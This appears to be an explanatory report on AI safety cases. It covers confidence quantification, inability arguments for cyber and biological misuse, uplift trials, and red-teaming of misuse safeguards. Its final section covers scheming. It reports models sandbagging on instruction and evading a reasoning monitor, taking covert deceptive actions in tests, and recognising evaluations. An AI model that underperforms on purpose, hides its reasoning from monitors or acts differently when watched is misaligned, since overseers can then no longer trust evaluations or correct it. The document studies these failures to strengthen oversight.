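Suppose each of two legs has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the claim is true if either leg is sound. If the legs fail independently, both are unsound only 1% of the time. But suppose half of each leg's doubt comes from one shared assumption, such as the completeness of the logs. That assumption fails 5% of the time, which makes both legs unsound. Separate faults make both unsound in only about another 0.3% of cases, so the total doubt is about 5%. A third leg with the same assumption would barely help, because the total can't fall below 5%.

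The 10% also has to be the chance that the leg is unsound, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the claim is false after seeing the leg's evidence. If the company started at 80% confidence and each leg alone would raise that to 90%, each leg has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Together they raise the odds from 4:1 to about 20:1, which leaves nearly 5% doubt even when the two results are independent. Multiplying 10% by 10% would count the company's initial confidence twice.

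Bloomfield and Rushby show how much independence matters when the legs are weak. Two legs that each deserve 49% confidence give 74% if they are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they cover the same ground, to 98%, if they cover completely different ground. The best second leg is one that would be unlikely to succeed if the claim were false, even given that the first leg succeeded. After a long run of clean tests, another clean test is likely whether or not the claim is true, so it adds little. An analysis of the access rules could still find a serious hole, so a clean result from it adds more.

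Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled a case that combined testing with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its result is favourable. An invented example shows how. The company tries its agent in a copied network and then on live tasks, using the same monitor for both trials. There is a 5% chance that the monitor is broken and never raises an alarm. If it works, it is so sensitive that even a safe agent often sets it off. When the monitor works, a safe agent has a 50% chance of getting through the copied-network trial without an alarm, and an unsafe one has a 5% chance. For the longer live trial, the chances are 20% and 2%.

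| Trials without an alarm | Confidence that the agent is safe | Chance that the monitor is broken |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% | 5% |
| Copied network only | 96% | 11% |
| Live tasks only | 93% | 24% |
| Both | 92% | 40% |

Either trial alone raises the company's confidence, but both together leave it lower than either would alone. Two silent trials are unlikely with a working monitor, even for a safe agent, so the silence suggests that the monitor is broken. The company can check this by planting a forbidden action in the logs. If the monitor raises an alarm, it isn't broken, and confidence after the two trials rises to 99.8%. This backing evidence is far more useful here than the second leg.

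### Calculating confidence in a whole case

A complete case has both chains and legs, so calculating one number for it requires a rule for each kind of step. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply confidences or add doubts throughout a case. In their 2025 report, they no longer recommend this for general use, because it treats every group of subclaims alike. The table shows their calculations for three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

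| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how their doubts are related | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All must be true, and each builds on the ones before | Multiply, using the confidence in each given the ones before (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
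| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the same claim, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the same claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Depending on how the subclaims relate, confidence in the claim they support can therefore be anywhere from 55% to 99.7%. Misjudging that relation can cause a much larger error than putting a subclaim at 85% instead of 80%.

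The rule for independent legs also has a flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby take two legs with 95% and 90% confidence, which together give 99.5%. They then multiply by 90% confidence that the legs are diverse and independent, and get 89.5%. But this is lower than the 95% from the stronger leg alone. If the legs overlap, the company still has the stronger leg, so the combined confidence should lie between 95% and 99.5%.

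#### A frontier AI case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the older rules to an inability argument about cyber attacks. Part of the argument is that if someone uses the AI system for a new type of attack, the developer will detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the paper's estimates for these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives 22%, while adding the doubts gives 115%, which leaves no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider multiplication correct here, because each step starts where the one before ends and each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

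The paper also calculates that, to have 95% confidence in a small fragment with seven components, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each one. According to the paper, developers probably can't reach such figures, especially for claims about the future, and a whole case would probably be harder still. It adds that independent legs might help, as might a top claim that is itself about a probability.

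A case with a probability in its top claim still needs a separate figure for confidence in the argument. The paper compares this with a forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose predictions of sun are right 19 times out of 20. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10 million, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, and has 95% confidence in the argument. Suppose also that the chance is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The 5% doubt then contributes a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. For catastrophic harms, the overall risk may therefore depend much more on the doubt about the argument than on the probability in the top claim.

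The paper proposes getting estimates for the individual claims from a Delphi panel of language models. In an ordinary Delphi panel, experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Using language models makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but their agreement may be weak evidence. Models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes, as can two legs of an argument that rely on the same assumption.

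The paper concludes that the numbers are hard to justify but trying to produce them improves the safety case. Practitioners seem less hopeful. In an interview study the paper cites, one of 19 viewed quantitative methods positively, 13 viewed them negatively, and the rest had no clear opinion.

#### Separating doubt from disbelief

A single probability can't distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a claim might give it 50%, and so might someone with 49 observations for it and 49 against. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, keep these apart by using subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for a claim and s against, the usual formulas are:

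belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 100%. With 49 on each side, belief and disbelief are 49% each and uncertainty is only 2%.

The method is compositional, meaning it calculates the opinion on each claim from the opinions on the items directly below it. It also makes the warrant for each step explicit, because the safety case's author has to state how far to believe the claim if the evidence below it holds, and how far if it doesn't. In Herd and colleagues' small example, every link gets 95% belief and 5% uncertainty. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is 86%, and the other 14% is uncertainty from the links. With mixed evidence, the result is 74% belief, 5% disbelief and 21% uncertainty.

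This is useful for indirect evidence because a weak link stays visible even when the measurements improve. But the inputs in the example are invented, and Herd and colleagues leave open how authors should choose them. The rules for joining claims and for adding up separate evidence also assume independent sources. Herd and colleagues concede this is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model, and leave the problem to later work.

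### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

A method for quantifying confidence in a safety case can follow the rules of probability and still give absurd answers. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods. They reproduced each method's published example where they could, then changed it to see whether the answer still made sense. They kept the original weights and rules wherever possible so that nobody could blame the results on misuse of the method. They found counterexamples to nine methods. For two of the others they had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example didn't suit the exercise.

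In one counterexample, a case deals with 21 hazards and the method rates the support for its main safety claim at 0.801 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway then lowered the rating for one hazard from 0.8 to 0.05, as if the evidence about it had collapsed. The rating for the whole case fell only to 0.765, and the method still counted the case as acceptable. Good evidence about the other 20 hazards had hidden the problem, even though a single hazard might be enough to cause an accident.

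They next merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The rating fell from 0.765 to 0.079. How finely analysts divide a list of hazards is largely arbitrary, so it shouldn't decide whether a case passes.

Another method has an input for confidence that the hazard analysis is complete. Lowering this input from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%, although someone who almost completely distrusts the list of hazards has little reason to trust a case built on it. A method based on a questionnaire could give very high confidence in a hazard log written by two engineers known to be incompetent, because its questions covered whether information on their competence existed but not what it showed.

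Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence supporting the methods and found little. One group compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students, but had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. Another group asked 21 safety experts whether its method would make assessments more accurate, and 13 agreed that it would, but nobody had checked whether they were right.

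#### Replies to the criticism

Supporters could say that the counterexamples are rare exceptions and that the methods usually work. Graydon and Holloway answer that this is possible, but only studies of typical analysts and cases could show it. Supporters could also say that assessors need some method and that a systematic one is better than none. Graydon and Holloway reply that a systematic method can still be consistently wrong, and that readers may trust a precise figure more than a verbal judgement with equally little support.

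Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, where decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also give an example against relying on numbers. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about how the seals would behave in the cold.

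Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply is that the older methods try to decide whether an argument is sound and measure confidence in it at once. Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to check soundness first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. They say Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not apply to their 2025 method.

The soundness check deals with the example with 21 hazards, since assessors would reject a case with almost no support for one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby's averaging rule would not be enough by itself. If each hazard had an equal share of the risk, the rule would lower confidence only from 80% to 76%, much like the method that Graydon and Holloway criticised. An average can also exceed the confidence in the weakest subclaim, so it can't be the probability that the system handles every hazard, though it could be the probability that the system handles whichever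 one occurs. A safety case that reports such a figure has to state which probability the figure represents.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument and find its weak parts, and they don't expect the final figure to mean much by itself. The company could use its chain of inferences about leaked secrets in this way. Raising confidence in the decoy comparison from 97% to 99% would lift the total from 75% to 76%. Raising confidence that test behaviour carries over to the live network from 90% to 98% would lift it to 81%. The company should therefore work on the link between tests and live use before it runs more decoy tests, and that would still be true if the estimates were moderately wrong.

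The final figure would need further testing before it could be used to decide whether to deploy a system. Graydon and Holloway propose that researchers check whether different assessors get similar answers for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar answers, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. A panel of language models might give similar answers, but Graydon and Holloway note that a method that always reported medium confidence would also be perfectly repeatable.

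## Claims that a model does not enable serious misuse

A company can log everything its own coding agent does. The developer of the language model inside that agent has to support a broader claim, that the model won't help anyone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The developer wouldn't see most of an attacker's work, so it has to use tests of what the model can do to infer whether the claim is true.

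The simplest argument, known as the inability argument, is that the model couldn't give serious help with misuse even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version for cyber attacks as a proof of concept. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), some of whose staff worked on the template, says a full case would also need arguments about the developer's safety culture and staff training.

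### From cyber risk to a test score

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To make this claim testable, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then claims that the AI model can't raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Safety researchers call such an improvement "uplift".

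Testers can't let people attack real infrastructure, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They set a pass mark for each tier from the scores that people in that tier get without the model. If the model scores below the apprentice mark, they conclude that it can't provide the uplift, though no step in this argument is conclusive.

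| Step | How it can fail | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| From cyber risk to a list of risk models | The list leaves out an attack that the model makes possible | Advice from governments, which know of secret methods, and monitoring for new kinds of attack |
| From a risk model to practice tasks | The tasks leave out a skill that real attacks need | Experiments on whether task scores predict success in realistic attacks |
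| From practice tasks to a pass mark | The mark doesn't match what an apprentice can really do | Tests on people of known skill who have reason to try hard |
| From the pass mark to the model's score | The testers didn't get the model's best performance | Better prompts and tools, further training on similar tasks, and independent review of the records |
| From a low score to a lack of ability | The model underperformed on purpose | Further training on correct solutions, which may bring out a hidden ability |
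| From today's ability to next year's | Someone builds better tools around the same model | A lower pass mark, repeated tests, and the power to withdraw the model |

For the first step, Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the easiest risk models. They reason that if an AI model can't help with the simplest harmful attack, it is unlikely to help with a harder one. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes starting with the most severe outcome instead. Starting with the easiest attacks saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that the same things are hard for AI models and people.

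Entirely new kinds of attack can't go on the list, so the template relies on detection and shutdown, similar to the chain that got only 22% confidence in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Goemans and colleagues also point out that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, and that nobody can withdraw one whose weights are already public.

Testing a model alone can miss what a person and the model can do together. Suppose an attack has ten steps, of which the person can do six and the model the other four. Each would fail alone, but together they would succeed. This is a reason to run trials in which people use the model. Automated tests are still necessary, because a skilled attacker could build an agent around the model that achieves more than anyone could by asking it questions.

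### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. When the concern is the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work helps little. Even then, a hostile state might have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, and attackers rarely publish their improvements. The developer can allow for this by setting the pass mark well below the dangerous level.

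A model trained to decline dangerous requests may also decline test questions, and counting those refusals as wrong answers can understate its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives two scores for its tests of practical biology, one of which counts every refusal as correct. The expert baseline for the tacit knowledge test uses the experts' most common answers, and the baselines for the other tests estimate the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

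| Test | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

On tacit knowledge, Astra scores below the experts by one count and above them by the other. The true figure is probably between them, because the model wouldn't have answered every refused question correctly. The table also gives a reason to doubt the shortcut of testing only the easiest risk models. Astra did worse than the experts on well-known published protocols but better on unpublished ones, which OpenAI designed to require hands-on experience.

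Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct for. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do it. When OpenAI later told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model lowered its accuracy from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had failed on purpose.

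This experiment shows that a developer can't rule out sandbagging just because its monitors found none, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbags when nobody asks it to. OpenAI concedes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Training the model on correct solutions is a better check, but Goemans and colleagues note that this can also fail, for example if the solutions don't suit the way the model works.

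### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

If a model finds and exploits a flaw in a test system, that shows it has the ability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because it may have had a poor prompt, too little time or a reason to refuse. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra might be able to do.

Failing a test can be much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than passing is that it has one. Suppose a model without the ability fails 99% of the time, and a model with it fails 40% of the time because the testers didn't get its best performance. A failure is then about 2.5 times as likely from the model without the ability, while a pass is 60 times as likely from the model with it. Given these likelihood ratios, someone who started at even odds would be 71% sure of inability after a failure, but 98% sure of ability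 after a pass. Further failures add little if the same poor prompt caused them all.

A pass can mislead too, most obviously when the model has seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

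A model's failure in a test of dangerous capabilities would be stronger evidence of safety if the developer could explain it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases that treat a system as safe because the developer couldn't find problems at the point of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They want AI developers to make similar decisions early, for instance by changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons.

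If the developer had removed the relevant material from the training data, one would expect low scores, and poor elicitation would be a less likely explanation for them. The criticism is less convincing as an argument for relying less on tests. New training methods lack the track record of aircraft engineering, so developers would still have to test whether the removal had worked.

### A trial in a real laboratory

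Written tests can't show whether a model helps a beginner do practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The others had only the internet, without AI tools. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

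The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, one of which was growing cells.

| | With language models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the three central tasks | 27% | 12% | 2.25 |
| Result for the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Result for growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Later estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

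The forecast came from a survey of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). They expected language models to more than double the success rate. The trial found no significant difference, but so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

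After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. This produced the estimate of about 1.4 times, with an 86% probability that the AI models help at least a little. The interval runs from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit and includes the 2.25 that the forecasters expected. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers hadn't planned it in advance. But the people with models also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

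By mid-2025 the leading models were outscoring experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, yet beginners who used them showed little measurable benefit in the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't tell when a model is wrong and don't know what to ask next. For one task the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

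The low uplift could also be an elicitation failure, this time by the users. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those with access never gave a model an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

#### What the trial shows about newer models

The trial is direct, though not very precise, evidence for the claim that mid-2025 models gave beginners little help with these tasks in this laboratory over eight weeks. For a claim about misuse of a model released in late 2026, all three gaps are present. The system is different. The property is different because participants practised separate tasks and didn't have to carry out a whole project. The operating context is different because a real attacker would have to obtain materials and equipment, which could make success harder, but might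 also have more time, money and training.

The change of system matters most, and it weakens the argument for safety. Newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them, so the uplift has probably grown. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is still good evidence for the narrower claim that a high score on a written test doesn't translate directly into practical help for beginners.

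A developer can't use this trial alone to estimate uplift from newer models' scores, because it provides only one point on the curve relating scores to uplift. If last year's models scored 40% on a written test and gave an uplift of 1.4, the developer still couldn't calculate the uplift for a model that scored 60%. Researchers would need at least a second trial with stronger models, and developers would probably have replaced those models too by the time the results appeared. The results of this trial appeared six months after its laboratory work ended in August 2025.

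### How "cannot rule out" became the standard

An inability argument needs every step to hold, and the tests get less useful as models get better at them. Developers have responded by adding safeguards once they can no longer show that a model isn't dangerous, rather than waiting for proof that it is. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because, according to the model's *System card*, the company couldn't rule out that the model gave the level of help with weapons that called for them.

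The rule makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If unnecessary safeguards would cost £10 million and a missing safeguard could lead to £1 billion of harm, the safeguards are worth having if the chance that they are needed exceeds 1%. But although "we cannot rule it out" is a good reason for precautions, it is a poor estimate of danger, because it describes the developer's evidence and can be true of a harmless model that nobody has tested properly.

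#### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework includes High and Critical capability thresholds. A model is Critical in cyber security if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

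OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that, based on preliminary tests and expert opinion, the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

On 1 September OpenAI went further and concluded that Astra does meet the threshold. By then experts had tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it had found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This evidence is much more direct than a score on practice tasks, because the testers observed the dangerous ability itself on real software. Some inference is still needed, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI describes only a few. If OpenAI is wrong that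 Astra meets the threshold, the result is too much caution, so this conclusion can rest on weaker evidence than the opposite conclusion would need.

In biology, OpenAI kept to the precautionary rule. A model meets the High threshold if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. Astra scored above the expert baseline on three of the four tests in the earlier table when refusals are counted as correct, so OpenAI treats it as High. OpenAI adds that laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion. The findings of Hong and colleagues show why, since a model can beat experts on written tests and still give beginners little help in the laboratory.

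#### Anthropic and its CB thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model has reached CB-1, so it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic also judged that the model has not reached CB-2, which would require it to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

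The CB-2 judgement is still an inability argument, but in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called it much less clear than for previous models. In September, Anthropic held the judgement "with some uncertainty". If Anthropic applied "cannot rule out" as strictly as possible, any uncertainty would be enough to treat the model as CB-2. In practice, ruling something out means reducing the doubt to an acceptable level, and a safety case should state that level.

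An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Much of it is the opinion of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that in one automated test, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They ask Anthropic to give the model more computing time or to publish how its score changes as computing time increases. If the score was still rising when the model reached its limit, it reflects that limit as well as the model's ability. The reviewers also object that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks, although outsiders had examined other risks.

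The wording of the threshold also matters. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a public record of changes to companies' policies, CB-2 used to mean assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. "Below CB-2" may therefore now allow more uplift than a reader of the old wording would expect.

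### When the claim depends on safeguards

Once a developer accepts that a model could give serious help with misuse, the developer has to switch to a control argument about its safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes this switch.

Developers often report what share of harmful requests a model refuses. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a clear improvement, but a refusal rate is only a proxy for safety. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a patient user would need about 12 attempts on average. OpenAI's other safeguards, including abuse classifiers, would make this harder, so the important measure is the effort needed to get past all the safeguards together.

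*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds its case on that number. The developer collects a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. It then pays a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and get useful answers to these requests. For each member, it records the number of successful requests over time. The developer doesn't ban accounts during the test, but adds the delay a ban would have caused, as estimated by a separate team. The result is a curve of the time needed to get any given number of answers.

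#### From effort to risk

To turn this curve into an estimate of risk, the developer needs to know how many people attempt the harm each year (a), how much damage a success does (D), and the chance of success after working for a time t, written p(t). The expected harm is

a × D × the average of p(t) over the times that people are willing to spend

The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds. Safeguards come into the calculation as a delay. If a user could make r requests in r/Q days without safeguards, where Q is the number of requests per day, and evading the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, then

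p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

With safeguards, the user makes the same progress but takes longer. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people a year each work for 60 days before giving up, and that a success would cause £1 billion of damage. The red team finds that evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, so each person gets as much done in 60 days with safeguards as in 30 days without them.

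| | Chance of success per person | Expected successes a year | Expected yearly harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 0.01 | None |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | 0.10 | £90 million |
| Model with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.03 | £20 million |

With a limit of £25 million, the developer could release the safeguarded model. But the red team's results provide only the delay, while the number of attempts, the damage and the chances of success come largely from expert judgement. If 20 people a year tried instead of ten, the added harm would be £40 million, which is above the limit. The safeguards would still cut the added harm by 78%, because a and D cancel out. The method is therefore better at comparing safeguards than at showing that a risk is below a fixed limit, which is what the top claim requires.

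Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think such a model is generally more helpful than no model. Goemans and colleagues state their threshold in words because they think a number would seem more rigorous than the evidence justifies.

#### Assumptions about the attackers

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions behind the calculation are false, but they think developers can choose cautious versions of all of them. For example, the calculation uses a fixed number of attempts each year, but a model that makes success more likely may also encourage more people to try. It also treats attempts as independent, but one published way around the safeguards could help everyone at once.

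That possibility also limits what the red team's times can show. The case requires red team members to be more skilled on average than individual beginners, with at least the same resources and good pay for success. Such a team is a fair substitute for attackers who all work alone. If attackers share what they find, each can benefit from the fastest person among thousands, and a small red team may not include anyone as good. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release, searching the internet and black markets for new methods as a real attacker would.

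The developer also promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether this is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because beginners need a long time to use the model's help. The argument doesn't work for a harm that someone could cause in a few days or with a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

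It also covers only beginners with less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show separately that the model adds no serious risk through anyone else. That would be difficult for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic thinks could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A well-funded group could hire better people than the red team and keep its methods secret, so the red team's times wouldn't be a cautious estimate of how long that group would take.

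Finally, the red team's results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as it did in testing. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues could argue that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. OpenAI's sandbagging experiment makes that harder to assume for Astra, so even a safety case about human attackers now needs evidence about the model's own behaviour.

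## Claims that a model will not act against its developers' intentions

If a developer can't show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, the safety case depends partly on how the model uses them. The case then has to include a claim that the model won't act against its developers' intentions, for example by hiding its mistakes, weakening monitoring or sabotaging research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) deals with the covert form of this misconduct, called scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned with its developers' intentions while pursuing another aim.

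No simple test can directly show that a model will not act against its developers' intentions. Suppose the company gives its coding agent 1,000 tests that tempt it to switch off a monitor, and it never does. The agent may be aligned, or it may behave well only because it expects someone to check. OpenAI compares an agent that behaves well for the latter reason to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks. From outside, he looks as honest as his colleagues and more successful. The two kinds of agent would behave differently only when they believed nobody was checking, which is hard to arrange in a test.

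Training creates the same problem. Developers normally train a model until a fault stops appearing, then conclude that they have fixed it. If the fault is scheming, the model may instead have learned to hide it better.

Claims about conduct are easier to test than claims about motives. For example, the company can measure whether the agent switches off a monitor in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, if it runs enough realistic ones. Safety cases include claims about motives to cover situations that nobody has observed, such as a rare chance to do lasting damage undetected. The author infers a motive from the observed conduct, then infers future conduct from the motive, and either inference can be wrong.

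### Tests of behaviour

A safety case that infers good conduct in use from good conduct in tests needs the side-claim that the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make this side-claim false.

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when it and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, tried to train scheming out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. As a proxy for scheming, they measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught each model written rules against deception and trained it to reason about them before acting. The tests covered more than 180 situations and were built separately by other researchers using different methods, so the models couldn't pass just by repeating responses learned in training.

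| Measure | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% | About 30 times |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | About 30 times |
| Deception in conversations typical of real use | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2 times |

OpenAI warns against comparing the last row directly with the others, because it was measured differently. But the conversations in that row are closer to real use, and OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the improvement there was so much smaller.

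One possible reason is evaluation awareness. After the training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added some. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model doesn't suspect a test.

As a rough calculation, suppose o3 recognised no tests before the training, and afterwards recognised 80% of them and took no covert actions in those. All its covert actions would then come from the other 20% of tests, at a rate of 2%, which is five times the measured rate but far below the original 13%. For awareness to explain the whole improvement, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests. The training therefore probably did reduce covert actions, but the reduction in real use could be much smaller than the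 table suggests. Counting the model's remarks about being tested can't show how many tests it recognised, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The improvement also applies to only one version of each model. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that a safety-trained model's deceptive actions increased again when the researchers gave it further training aimed only at performance. A safety case for a later version would need new tests to support the 0.4% figure.

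#### Newer models

OpenAI found in 2025 that ordinary training to improve a model's abilities also made it more aware of being tested, so the problem was likely to get worse. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its findings on each model, gives some support for this. In August 2025 Apollo found that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of its tests. The next month it found strong evaluation awareness and evidence of deliberate underperformance in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed.

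OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models, published in September 2026, recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and stop further work if this recognition passes a set threshold, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. This is sensible, but developers who train a model to stay below the threshold may only teach it to stop writing about tests.

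Apollo has also changed the kind of conclusion it draws. In December 2025 it judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming, which is an inability argument. GPT-5.3-Codex then achieved near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research. In its April 2026 summary for GPT-5.5, Apollo instead reported no evidence of substantially higher risk than in earlier models, and its July summary for GPT-5.6 Sol was similar. A series of such comparisons can miss a gradual increase in risk. If each of five releases were 20% riskier than the one before, and no comparison detected the change, the last would be about 2.5 times as risky as the model that preceded all five.

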